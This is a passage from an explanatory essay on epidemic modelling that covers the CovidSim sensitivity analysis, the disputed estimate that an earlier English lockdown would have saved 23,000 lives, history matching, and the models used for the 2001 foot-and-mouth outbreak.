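The method could miss an input that matters only in combination with another, because it combines only inputs that have already shown an effect separately. A polynomial also suits smooth relationships best. In *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025) review formulas and machine-learning programs that stand in for slow simulators, and they warn that many statistical versions handle sudden jumps and tipping points poorly. CovidSim switches its restrictions on and off at fixed thresholds, so the polynomial could have the same problem here.

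### How far the projected deaths spread

The main study covered two of Report 9's suppression scenarios, with 3,000 runs for each. Both scenarios combined all four suppression measures, and weekly intensive care cases determined when distancing and closures switched on and off.

| | Strict scenario | Loose scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start and stop restrictions | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
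| Share of variance from the three main inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Share of variance from all 19 inputs acting singly | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Average coefficient of variation of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average coefficient of variation of deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification factor | 3.13 | 1.99 |

For the strict scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths, and the current version of CovidSim gives 9,500 with the same inputs. When Edeling and colleagues varied the inputs, the mean was almost double that. The distribution had a long tail, with a small probability of five or six times as many deaths as in Report 9 (roughly 44,000 to 52,000). Report 9's figure was near the lower end of the 68% interval. If equal shares of the distribution lie on either side of that interval, the chance of a higher death toll was about 84%.

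Part of the difference probably comes from the ranges, so it doesn't necessarily show that Ferguson and colleagues picked optimistic inputs. The delay before isolation was one day in Report 9, but the range of 0.5 to 3.5 days averages two, so the average simulated patient took twice as long to isolate. The range for quarantine compliance would tend to reduce deaths, since it starts at Report 9's value of 50% and goes up to 90%, but compliance had much less influence on the result. Some of the increase also arises because infections multiply, so a bad combination of inputs adds more deaths than a good one prevents.

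In the loose scenario, CovidSim with its default inputs projected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, it could reach that number in less than 200 days. A single curve would not show a health minister this possibility. Edeling and colleagues similarly note that one projection may stay below hospital bed capacity even though the model gives a substantial chance of exceeding it.

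They expect such information to influence decisions significantly. It might have changed plans for beds and staff, but it is less likely to have changed the main choice in March 2020. Even in the tail of the strict scenario, deaths were only about a fifth of the 250,000 that Report 9 projected under its best mitigation package, and a tenth of the 510,000 it projected without any measures. The margin is smaller for the loose scenario, where Report 9's projection was again near the lower end of the 68% interval.

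### The three inputs behind most of the spread

The latent period had the most influence at the start of the epidemic, but only briefly, because it affects how fast an epidemic grows more than how large it becomes.

The amount of contact under distancing then became important, followed by the delay before case isolation. Both are assumptions about how people behave under restrictions. Edeling and colleagues conclude that inputs about control measures and behaviour had the most influence, while those about places had comparatively little. This supports the economists' complaint that Report 9's suppression results depended heavily on unsourced assumptions about contacts.

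A rough calculation shows why contact under distancing matters so much. About a third of transmission in Report 9 happens in the community, so raising community contacts from 15% to 35% of normal adds about 7% of normal transmission. If R0 is 2.4, that increases R by 0.16. Under suppression, R could rise from 0.80 to 0.96, and the average chain from each infection would grow from five cases to 25. In an extra analysis, with triggers estimated from British hospital data, Edeling and colleagues found that the mean R stayed almost exactly at 1 after the early weeks, while R in individual runs moved above and below 1 as restrictions went on and off.

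The delay before isolation, by contrast, ranks high partly because its range is wide. The longest delay tested is seven times the shortest, whereas all seven inputs about places vary by only 20% either side of their defaults. In relative terms, the delay varies almost four times as much. If two inputs have equally strong effects and one varies four times as much, it contributes about 16 times as much variance to the output. So the inputs about places may have contributed little partly because their ranges were narrow.

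Range only partly explains the ranking. The delay before household quarantine had exactly the same range as the delay before case isolation but contributed much less. The exponent for contact by age had the widest relative range in the study and didn't reach the top three either. Isolation delay seems to be a powerful input in CovidSim, but a ranking by variance reflects both the strength of an input's effect and how uncertain the researchers thought the input was.

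### What an amplification factor of three means

Because the choice of ranges was partly arbitrary, Edeling and colleagues also calculated how much the model magnifies whatever uncertainty goes into it. They divided the average coefficient of variation of the output by that of the inputs:

amplification = [(1/N) Σ σₙ/μₙ] / [(1/d) Σ σᵢ/μᵢ]

The top line averages over the N points in time at which the model reports deaths, and the bottom line over the d = 19 inputs. In both, σ is a standard deviation and μ a mean. The strict scenario gives 0.610/0.195 = 3.13 and the loose one 0.387/0.195 = 1.99. A value below 1 would mean that the model dampens uncertainty. The strict scenario has the higher factor, despite far fewer deaths, because its long tail is large compared with its mean.

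The abstract describes this as uncertainty magnified "by up to 300%". The factor compares the effect of varying all 19 inputs together with the average spread of just one. It does not mean that a 10% error in an input would cause a 30% error in deaths. For example, if nine independent inputs each have a coefficient of variation of 0.195, their product has a coefficient of about 0.63, slightly more than three times as large, but a 10% error in any one input still causes only a 10% error in the product.

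An amplification factor of three is therefore not evidence that CovidSim is unusually fragile. The factor also depends on which inputs the researchers include, since adding one with a wide range and no effect on the output would raise the denominator and lower the factor. It is useful mainly for comparing scenarios that have the same inputs and ranges, as these two do. Here, the policy with fewer deaths also had greater relative uncertainty in its death toll.

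### Chance, and the deaths that occurred

CovidSim uses four random seeds, numbers that determine its sequences of random draws. Two affect how the program builds its artificial population, and two affect who infects whom. Edeling and colleagues varied only the seeds in 81 runs of the strict scenario and found a much smaller spread in deaths than when they varied the 19 inputs. They therefore kept the seeds fixed in the main study. They caution that chance could matter more for diseases with few cases, such as measles.

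Even the wider bands from the main study did not match actual UK deaths well. Deaths rose sooner than in either scenario, and the strict scenario clearly projected too few, though the loose scenario came closer. Edeling and colleagues concluded, as Rice and colleagues had, that the epidemic must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed.

They also tried to make the policy triggers more realistic. They estimated that British hospitals were admitting 1,987 COVID-19 patients a week on 25 March 2020, with 12% going to intensive care, which gives a starting trigger of 238 intensive care admissions a week.

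However, the 1,987 is a seven-day rolling average. If it counts admissions per day, the weekly trigger should have been about seven times higher. To set the trigger for ending restrictions, they used data from 13 May, when the stay-at-home order ended, and got 46. The results still resembled those of the main study. Changing the triggers alone could not close the gap, and they thought that changing R0 and the starting date would do more.

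No choice of triggers could match British policy exactly, because the government reopened schools and ended distancing on different days. The model also lacked some routes of infection, such as spread within hospitals and care homes. If the form of the model or the scenario is wrong, varying 19 inputs may only produce a wide range of predictions that still misses the actual outcome. One remedy is history matching, which rules out combinations of inputs that contradict the observed data. Edeling and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a fast approximation of CovidSim would let researchers update the input ranges as new data on deaths arrive.

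They also point out that Ferguson and colleagues never claimed their inputs would reproduce the following months' deaths. The poor match is a reason not to read the suppression figures as forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about whether suppression was the right choice.

### What the ranking leaves out

R0 and the policy triggers have no Sobol index in this study because Edeling and colleagues treated them as part of the scenario, following Report 9, which gives separate results for each R0. They acknowledge that they could have treated R0 and the triggers like any other input. R0 would probably have ranked high, since Report 9's projected deaths under suppression more than doubled across its range of R0. Moving from the strict scenario to the loose one, which changes R0 and the triggers together, raises the default projection about fivefold. This increase is as large as the gap between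 Report 9's figure and the far tail of the strict scenario's projections.

The IFR is also missing from the 19. Its importance can be roughly estimated by assuming that deaths rise in proportion to it. If every value between Report 9's limits of 0.4% and 1.4% is equally likely, the IFR has a coefficient of variation of 0.32. Added to the spread that Edeling and colleagues found, this variation would account for about a fifth of the variance in the strict scenario and more than a third in the loose one, which would make the IFR a strong candidate for the top three.

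This estimate may be too high for a policy that depends on intensive care cases. If the virus killed twice as many of the people it infected but sent the same number to intensive care, deaths would double. If it also sent twice as many to intensive care, restrictions would start after about half as many infections, which would prevent some of the extra deaths.

The study also treated the inputs as independent, so a high value of one did not make a high value of another more likely. Real behaviours are probably linked, since a population that is tired of distancing may also be slow to isolate. If high contact always came with slow isolation in the two-input example, and low contact with fast isolation, deaths would be either 10,000 or 60,000, and the variance would rise from 350 to 625. If several kinds of compliance fail together, the true tail could be longer than the one in the study.

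### Whether a few inputs dominate other models

In other individual-based models, a few inputs also have much of the influence, but they are not always the same inputs. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, simulated four ways for the Netherlands to leave lockdown, using a population of one million and taking the peak number of patients in intensive care as their main output. In the three strategies that relied on general restrictions, the share of people who complied accounted for at least 30% of the variance in that peak. For a strategy of repeated lockdowns, it accounted for about 70%.

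In the fourth strategy, contact tracing, about half the variance came from the delay between a person becoming infectious and the authorities identifying them. The share of contacts traced before they became infectious mattered less by itself, although it interacted with the delay. This suggests that a health ministry may do more good by spending money on faster tracing than on wider tracing. The result also fits CovidSim, where isolation delay was important. As in CovidSim, chance mattered little, and the random seed caused no more than 5% of the variance.

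Gugole and colleagues also come closest to comparing R0 with behaviour. When they varied R0, mostly between 2.0 and 3.0, along with three other inputs unrelated to policy, the distribution of the peak number of patients changed shape only slightly. This is some evidence that behaviour matters more, at least when R0 is already fairly well known. But they left R0 out of the Sobol ranking to save computing time, and they say that anyone working out how strict a policy must be should include it.

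One of their results shows why inputs with low Sobol indices should not be ignored. In a strategy that reopened the country region by region, the interval between reopenings caused little of the variance, but all of the quarter of runs with the shortest intervals exceeded the capacity of 109 intensive care beds per million people. A Sobol index measures how much an input spreads out the results. An input can add little to that spread and still be decisive for whether the results exceed a threshold that matters to a hospital manager, such as bed capacity.

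Groen and colleagues at Brunel University London analysed the Flu and Coronavirus Simulator, which models people moving between the buildings of a real town or borough. In their simulations of the London borough of Brent, nearly all of the six inputs they varied affected deaths in the first 20 days. After that, the infection rate and the recovery time for mild illness mattered most. The infection rate's large effect is unsurprising, since the highest rate they tested was 40 times the lowest.

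In *Impact of geography on the importance of parameters in infectious disease models*, Saha, Ghorbani and colleagues then applied the same simulator to Harrow in London, Klaipėda in Lithuania and Călărași in Romania. They gave all three the same disease, age structure and restrictions, so that only the geography differed. In Călărași, people from a wide area share a few central shops and services, and the epidemic came in sharp, high waves. The infection rate influenced daily hospital admissions there most during the second wave, and the recovery time for mild cases had little effect. In Harrow, where shops and services are spread more evenly and the second wave lasted longer, the recovery time had a large effect.

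So a ranking from one place may not hold in another, even with the same program and virus. But Saha and colleagues varied only four inputs, and they could not measure interactions because they calculated only first-order indices. The Dutch and Brunel studies are also not fully independent checks on the CovidSim result. Edeling co-wrote the Dutch one, Derek Groen of Brunel worked on the CovidSim analysis, and the studies all used the same software to calculate the indices.

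*DEpiABS* (Gao, Li and An, 2026), from a group in Singapore, provides a more independent comparison. It describes a differentiable simulator, which lets a computer calculate directly how a small change in an input alters the output, making calibration much faster. The group still used Sobol indices for its sensitivity analysis, in the total form that includes interactions. The probabilities of meeting other people and of passing on the infection had the most influence on the number of infections. For deaths, the inputs that describe how illness progresses in each person mattered most. The result for deaths is partly built into the model, because a simulated person dies when the severity of their symptoms passes a threshold. CovidSim would probably have shown the same result if its severity inputs had been free to vary.

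Gao and colleagues also found that changing an input's range changed how the inputs ranked by influence. At first, the health inputs affected how many people went shopping or stayed at home more than how many went to hospital, which made little sense. They suspected that the range for the worsening of symptoms was too narrow, so that few simulated people became ill enough to need a hospital. When they widened it to include deadlier diseases, the health inputs became the strongest influence on hospital visits.

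## The estimate that an earlier English lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives

When Ferguson's team wrote Report 9 in March 2020, they had very little British data. By the end of the year, modellers had nine months of data on deaths, hospital admissions and antibody tests, and could calibrate many inputs that had been guesses in the spring. The best-known result of this later work appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). The inquiry, a public investigation chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded that the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier. It announced that, according to modelling, England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July.

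The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a study by Imperial's COVID-19 team, including Ferguson. Knock and colleagues estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave and that 25,600 would have died if lockdown had come a week earlier. The inquiry subtracted the second number from the first to get 23,000.

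The estimate of 25,600 deaths under an earlier lockdown has a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. If the form of the model and its fixed inputs are right, there is a 95% probability that the death toll would have been in that range. Subtracting these limits from the 48,600 first-wave deaths gives a rough range of 10,200 to 32,700 lives saved, or 21% to 67% of those deaths.

Neither the inquiry's press release nor its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives a range. The Executive Summary is more emphatic, stating that modelling "has established" a 48% reduction.

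That percentage seems to belong to a different period. In his written evidence to the inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) gives 48% as the reduction in deaths up to the end of November 2020. The first-wave numbers in the paper give a reduction of 47%. The two figures are close, but the period matters for one of Ferguson's explanations. He says the reduction wasn't much larger because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a milder spring, which cannot explain a figure that only covers deaths up to 1 July.

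### The model behind the estimate

Knock and colleagues used a compartmental model far more elaborate than the four-state SEIR version. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021), the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit examined in detail the version that Imperial had released in 2020. The model's simplest form divides a region's population into 17 age bands, care home residents and care home staff. Each of these 19 groups has 36 possible states, which makes 684 per region.

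Most of the states describe what happens after infection. Patients may go to a general ward or to intensive care and recover or die there, though some in intensive care move back to a general ward first. Each hospital state has two copies, one for patients with a positive test and one for patients without. Other states count the people who would test positive for the virus or for antibodies. Knock and colleagues fitted 26 free parameters separately in each of England's seven health service regions, using data on deaths, admissions, occupied beds and test results. A full set of fits took more than 100 days of processor time.

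The model's results depend mostly on one curve, a transmission rate that changes over time and multiplies most contact rates. This rate has to represent everything that affected contacts or infectiousness between March and December, including laws, official advice, people's own caution and the weather. Knock and colleagues drew it as a series of straight lines that could change slope on only 12 dates, nearly all of which coincided with government announcements or changes in the rules.

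In March 2020, the line could bend only on the 16th, when the government advised people to work from home and avoid contact, the 23rd, when it announced the lockdown, and the 25th, when the lockdown was in full effect. This left out the 4th, when a public information campaign began, the 13th, when people with symptoms had to isolate, and the 20th, when schools and pubs closed. If contacts fell steeply for three days after the 16th and then levelled off, the model could not reproduce that shape. It would have to fit a steady decline from the 16th to the 23rd and make up any remaining difference at lockdown.

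Knock and colleagues estimated that R0 was 2.8 (interval 2.5 to 3.3) and that R had fallen to 0.68 by the middle of the first lockdown. They found that only national lockdowns had consistently brought R below 1. When they reran the fitted model with the lockdown starting a week later, deaths rose to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). Ending the lockdown two weeks earlier in the model added only 9,400 deaths by December, with an interval that included zero. The start date matters more because infections are growing exponentially then, whereas few infections are left to multiply at the end of a successful lockdown.

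### Why a good fit leaves inputs open

A model fitted to this much data can still depend on assumed inputs, because even good data can determine how fast an epidemic grows without determining the parameters behind that growth.

The SEIR equations show why. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, and the exposed and infectious groups both grow at the same rate r. Replacing dE/dt with rE and dI/dt with rI gives

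(r + σ)E = βI

(r + γ)I = σE

Combining the two equations eliminates E and I and leaves β = (r + σ)(r + γ)/σ. Since R0 is β/γ, dividing by γ gives

R0 = (1 + r·L)(1 + r·D)

where L is the average latent period, 1/σ, and D is the average infectious period, 1/γ. Health authorities can observe r, but they cannot read L or D from a graph of cases.

If infections double every three days, r is 0.231 per day. With an infectious period of four days, R0 is 3.3 if the latent period is three days and 4.6 if it is six. Both versions fit the same growth perfectly. They disagree about what happens when people reduce their contacts:

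| | Latent period of 3 days | Latent period of 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Cut in transmission needed to bring R down to 1 | 69% | 78% |
| R after a 75% cut | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| R if infections later fall by about 5% a day | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Cut in transmission implied by that fall | 79% | 88% |

A 75% cut would end the epidemic in one version and leave it growing in the other. Waiting for more cases would not show which version is right, because the last two rows also fit an identical decline. An estimate of how much a lockdown reduced transmission therefore depends partly on a latent period that cannot be estimated from the case counts.

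Statisticians call this a lack of structural identifiability. Even perfect counts of infections during steady growth would not separate the parameters, but other kinds of data, such as records of who infected whom and when, can. A parameter is practically unidentifiable if perfect data would determine it but the available data are too few or too noisy. One way to check is to fix the parameter at a series of values and refit all the others each time. If the fit is almost equally good across a wide range, the data barely constrain that parameter, even if its published value looks precise.

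A perfect daily count of infections would show when transmission fell in March 2020, but no such count existed. Hospital data don't show the timing clearly, because some people went to hospital a few days after infection and others after several weeks. A sudden fall on 24 March and a gradual one over the preceding ten days can produce rather similar admissions. Allowing the transmission curve to bend only on chosen dates removes this ambiguity by assuming when transmission changed.

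Knock and colleagues fixed most of the delays between stages of illness at published values, as is usual. Wood and Wit point out that the resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty in those delays.

By the formula, when infections are growing or declining steadily, R is above 1 if the growth rate r is positive and below 1 if r is negative, whatever the latent and infectious periods (L and D) are. So whether R fell below 1 before the lockdown depends roughly on when infections stopped rising. Modellers have to work that out from hospital admissions and deaths, which requires the right estimates of the delays between infection and those events.

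### Rebuilding the model with other assumptions

Wood and Wit wrote their own version of the model. They left out random variation in transmission, which they thought mattered little in such large populations, and cut the computing time for a fit by a factor of about 10,000. This made it practical to relax assumptions that the original was too slow to test.

They began with two delays. The original model had an average of 4.6 days between infection and the start of symptoms, and cited a paper whose average was in fact 5.5 days. Wood and Wit used 5.8, from a review that included the cited paper. (Their abstract describes this as the value implied by the papers Knock and colleagues cite, which is slightly generous, but the extra 0.3 days is small.)

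Knock and colleagues made a plainer error in the delay from symptoms to hospital. They used an average of four days, but the paper they cited reports medians, which were five days for men and four for women. Their model assumes an exponential distribution for this delay, in which a few long waits pull the average up, so the median is only 69% of the average. If the overall median is 4.5 days, the average is 4.5/0.69, or about 6.5 days.

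Together, the changes lengthen the average time from infection to hospital from 8.6 days to 12.3. If admissions peaked on 2 April, counting back 8.6 days puts the peak in infections at about 24 March, just as lockdown began, while counting back 12.3 days puts it at about 21 March. This is only a sketch, because a real fit uses the whole distribution of delays. An error of less than four days matters here because the question is what happened in a single week.

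Wood and Wit also replaced the straight lines with a smoothing spline, a flexible curve fitted with a penalty for bending. The data determine the size of the penalty, and the curve can bend on any date. They added a stage in which people are ill but no longer infectious, because the original model's generation time was unrealistically long. In their version it was 6.2 days.

Wood and Wit also made the model follow the data more closely. When the original model predicted 200 deaths, it allowed a standard deviation of about 140, whereas ordinary counting variation would give 14. They thought this much random scatter gave the data too little weight relative to the prior assumptions, and they saw no sign of it in the hospital deaths. They also dropped the results of community tests, because testing capacity and eligibility kept changing.

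In the original model, R was well above 1 in every region just before the first lockdown. When the smooth curve was the only change, R was about 1. Shortening the generation time made R fall below 1 slightly later, if anything. When Wood and Wit also corrected the delays, the average R for England fell below 1 some days before lockdown, and infections were already declining when it began. The same happened before the second lockdown in November.

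The choice of dates accounts for much of the difference between the two analyses, but R clearly falls below 1 before lockdown only if the delays are also corrected. The smooth curve with the shorter delays puts R near 1 on 23 March, which is still far from the original finding.

Smoothing can also bias the estimated timing. If transmission fell overnight, a smoothing curve would spread some of the drop over earlier days, which could make the decline appear to begin too soon. Wood and Wit tested this by cutting the smoothing penalty to a quarter of its estimated size, and the timing barely changed. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some bias, because a smaller penalty doesn't remove the blurring in the hospital data.

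Wood and Wit's model also matched hospital data poorly in the two northern regions. Like the original, it left out infections caught in hospitals, which at times made up a quarter of hospital cases. They describe their credible intervals as a lower limit on the uncertainty. Their main result, that R was probably below 1 before lockdown, depends on trusting this kind of model to date the fall in infections.

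Wood and Wit themselves say that none of this shows that lockdowns did nothing, and their curve offers some evidence of an effect. R continued to fall after the first lockdown began, then rose again well before the government lifted restrictions, as they would expect if lockdown worked. At first, most infections are among people staying at home, who soon run out of household members to infect. Key workers, who still have to meet other people, then make up a growing share of infections, so the average R rises. Their analysis suggests that the earlier measures and voluntary caution achieved more than Knock and colleagues estimated, and that the legal order was probably not what first pushed R below 1.

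They also reject using the model to calculate how many people would have died under a different lockdown date, mainly because it cannot separate the effect of lockdown from other causes. The government introduced five sets of measures in three weeks, people were changing their behaviour anyway, and spring was arriving. The model combines all of these in a single transmission curve. Moving a segment of that curve to estimate the effect of lockdown assumes that lockdown caused the whole segment.

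### Other evidence on when infections peaked

Wood had already reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler method. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021), he used only daily deaths and published data on the time from infection to death to estimate the pattern of earlier infections that best explained the deaths. He found that fatal infections were declining before the UK's full lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they started to decline only a day or two after they did in the UK. He also modified an earlier Imperial model, which had allowed R to change only when governments acted, so that R followed a smooth curve. Infections again fell before lockdown.

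Wood and Wit cite a third kind of evidence, from REACT-2, a large survey that tested random samples of people in England for antibodies. People with antibodies reported when their symptoms had begun. Subtracting the average incubation period from those dates suggests that infections peaked about nine days before lockdown and that R was below 1 four days before it. These data avoid hospital delays, but they depend on people remembering when they fell ill, often long afterwards.

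Imperial responded mainly with revisions. The version that Knock and colleagues published in a journal in July 2021, a month after Wood and Wit had received their referees' reports, added a non-infectious stage before hospital and let the data determine the amount of scatter. Its estimate of R before the first lockdown was now below 1 in London and slightly lower than in the earlier version for the other regions. According to Wood and Wit, the paper did not mention their work and kept the 12 dates and both delays. Knock and colleagues checked their estimates of R with a separate method and noted that other British studies had also found that only national lockdowns reliably brought R below 1. Agreement among models is weaker evidence if they share assumptions about when transmission could change.

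According to Ferguson's witness statement, English hospitals reported 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in the week of 16 to 22 March and 9,117 in the following week, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 days. With Ferguson's average of nine days from infection to admission, the second week's patients caught the virus around 14 to 20 March. Infections would then have more than tripled from the previous week, which makes a peak as early as REACT-2's look doubtful. With Wood and Wit's 12.3 days, the same patients caught the virus around 11 to 17 March, mostly before the advice of the 16th could have had any effect. Either way, the figures provide little evidence about the last three days before lockdown, the period on which the two sides disagree most.

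Ferguson also writes that his team's late-March planning scenarios overestimated the effect of the 16 March measures and so predicted too early a peak in infections. He cites an Imperial study in which Sweden's voluntary measures took longer to bring R below 1 than British and Danish restrictions did, and reduced it by less. That is compatible with Wood's gap of a day or two. Ferguson adds that "we will never know" whether a more voluntary approach could have worked in Britain.

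The evidence that R was already close to 1 by 23 March seems fairly strong. The claim that R had fallen below 1 everywhere several days earlier is less certain because it depends on delays that nobody measured well in March 2020.

### What "a week earlier" meant

The day after the inquiry published its figure, an opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that one extra week of lockdown could almost halve deaths. It cited a review of studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The piece confuses the length of a lockdown with its starting date. If infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week, so stopping their growth a week sooner could easily halve the deaths. The sceptics have a better case that stopping this growth didn't require a legal order.

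In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Ed Humpherson, who runs Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, had just made a narrower version of the same criticism. He wrote to the inquiry on 19 February that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. He stressed that he was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions about the timing of lockdown.

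The inquiry had described 23,000 as the effect of bringing the mandatory lockdown forward by a week. According to the letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario also brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. The government would have had to advise people on about 9 March to avoid contact and order them on 16 March to stay at home. Humpherson acknowledges that Knock and colleagues did not spell this out in their paper.

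In a reply with the same title, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that "established" was too definitive. He wrote that the main report uses more suitable language, in which it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths, and that it includes an explanation of the uncertainty of such modelling. He did not quote an interval. He argued that overstating the certainty of one model did not affect the inquiry's overall finding, because Hallett had relied on all the evidence and used the model only as an illustration. On the scenario, he wrote that the role of the voluntary measures had not been made clear in the paper, and that Ferguson's confirmation to the regulator "does not change the position".

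Connah is right that the case for acting sooner does not depend on one model, but the clarification changes what the estimate means. Keeping the government's advice of 16 March and making it compulsory that same day would have been a different policy from the one modelled. If the rest of the model is correct, that policy would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, because the estimate includes the benefit of an extra week of voluntary measures.

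The clarification also makes the size of the estimate harder to understand. If infections are doubling every four days, starting every measure a week earlier removes 1.75 doublings and should reduce deaths by about 70%, but Knock and colleagues' reduction was only 47%. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which also moved both sets of measures, found 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June.

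Care homes may explain part of the gap. They accounted for about 28% of deaths, and in this model transmission between residents does not fall when contacts in the wider community fall. But even if earlier action had saved nobody in care homes, a 70% reduction elsewhere would have cut total deaths by about 50%. Slower growth in the fitted model could account for the rest. Humpherson and Connah don't discuss the discrepancy, which should be explained given the estimate's public importance.

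The clarification makes the 23,000 figure easier to reconcile with Wood and Wit. If advice and voluntary caution caused most of the fall in infections, giving that advice a week earlier would have saved many lives, with or without a legal order. The inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The two sides therefore disagree much more about whether a legal order was needed than about whether the government acted too late.

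### Keeping every parameter set that the data allow

History matching starts with every combination of inputs that seems possible and discards only those that clearly contradict the data, whereas ordinary calibration looks for the best-fitting values. Modellers could then simulate an earlier lockdown with each remaining combination and see how much the estimated number of lives saved varies.

To decide which combinations to discard, they calculate an implausibility score for each set of inputs x:

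I(x) = |z − E[f(x)]| / √(V_obs + V_em + V_chance + V_model)

Here z is an observed value, such as a week's hospital admissions, and E[f(x)] is the model's expected output for those inputs. The four variances represent errors in the observation, errors in predicting the model's output, random variation between runs, and differences between the model and reality. The usual cutoff is 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

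The prediction error comes from using an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the slow simulator. Modellers run the simulator only a few hundred or a few thousand times and train the emulator on the results. The emulator then predicts the output for untried inputs and estimates how wrong each prediction might be. Edeling and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they fitted a polynomial to CovidSim, but this method needs the emulator's estimate of its own error.

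For example, suppose a hospital system recorded 200 admissions and the emulator predicts 260 for one set of inputs. If the emulator's standard deviation is 15, its variance is 225. If the other three variances also add up to 225, the score is 60/√450, or 2.8, and the modellers keep the inputs. They then run the simulator again in the remaining region and train a better emulator there. If its standard deviation falls to 5 and it still predicts 260, the score rises to 60/√250, or 3.8, and they discard the inputs. They repeat these rounds, called waves, until the emulator's error is small compared with the other terms or they can rule out no more inputs.

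Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, applied history matching to an individual-based model of HIV in Uganda. The model had 22 uncertain inputs, and they compared its outputs with 18 observed quantities from demographic, behavioural and epidemiological data. After nine waves, the remaining region of input space was 10¹¹ times smaller than the original. A run with inputs from that region had a 65% probability of matching all 18 quantities at once.

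Spread evenly over 22 inputs, a hundred-billion-fold reduction is equivalent to narrowing each range only to about a third of its original width, because the 22nd root of 10¹¹ is about 3.2. Some ranges may narrow much more than that, and others hardly at all. Often the data restrict only a combination of inputs, as the growth rate restricts R0, L and D together, so each input can still vary widely if the others vary with it.

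The variance for the model's own shortcomings is the hardest to choose, and modellers usually set it by judgement. If it's too low, they may reject good parameter values because the model lacks something important, such as infections caught in hospital, and if it's very high, they rule out almost nothing. Every combination of values may also fail, which is useful to know because a conventional fit would still have produced a best estimate.

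History matching alone would not have corrected Knock and colleagues' 12 dates. If the transmission curve can bend only on those dates, every combination of inputs that history matching keeps will produce a curve that bends only there. To include Wood and Wit's alternative, the modellers would have to treat the dates, or the shape of the whole curve, as an uncertain input, and let the two delays vary as well. The remaining runs would then probably include some in which R fell below 1 before 23 March and others in which it did not, and each run would give its own estimate of the lives saved.

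## Foot-and-mouth disease and variant CJD in Britain

The argument about the first lockdown depended partly on delays that nobody had measured well. Modellers faced a similar difficulty in 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, spread through British farms. Their models supported killing apparently healthy animals on farms next to infected ones, partly because the modellers assumed that an infected farm could spread the virus for days before anyone noticed. Researchers later tested this assumption on live cattle and got conflicting results.

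Kahn (2009) writes in *Modeling disease spread* that an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers helped make policy because the agriculture ministry had started slowly. Vets were already killing the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms they believed had been exposed, for example by a vehicle. On 27 March the government added the contiguous cull, which covered farms bordering an infected one. Officials aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

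### What the farm models assumed

The models followed farms one by one, as CovidSim follows people. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, give a slightly refined version of the equation that Matt Keeling and others used in 2001. The rate at which an infectious farm i infects a susceptible farm j is

rate = (S_sheep·N_sheep,j^a + S_cow·N_cow,j^b) × (T_sheep·N_sheep,i^c + T_cow·N_cow,i^e) × K(d)

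N is the number of animals of each species. The first bracket gives the susceptibility of farm j, the second gives the infectiousness of farm i, and the function K decreases with the distance d between them. In the 2001 version, the powers a, b, c and e were all 1, so a farm with 400 cattle was four times as infectious as one with 100. With a power of 0.5, it would be only twice as infectious. The later version fits the epidemic better.

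The modellers estimated K from contact tracing. They fitted the other parameters separately for five regions, using the recorded totals of infected farms, culled farms and animals. They therefore estimated the effects of species and farm size from the outbreak data. Cattle farms and large farms were the most dangerous in these estimates.

The timing of infectiousness had much weaker support. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007) treat all the animals on a farm as becoming infectious at the same moment in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*. In *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013), a study of how modellers talk about uncertainty, one modeller recalled that useful data on the course of the disease in animals had been "rather limited". Modellers would write down assumptions about incubation periods and about how infectiousness related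 to symptoms, then ask a group of experts whether they looked reasonable.

Suppose signs appear on a farm nine days after infection and officials kill the animals a day later. If the farm becomes infectious on day five, it spreads the virus for five days, including four before signs appear. Killing the animals on neighbouring farms early would then stop some farms from spreading the virus undetected. But if the farm becomes infectious half a day after signs appear, it spreads the virus for only half a day, and faster reporting and slaughter could prevent almost all transmission.

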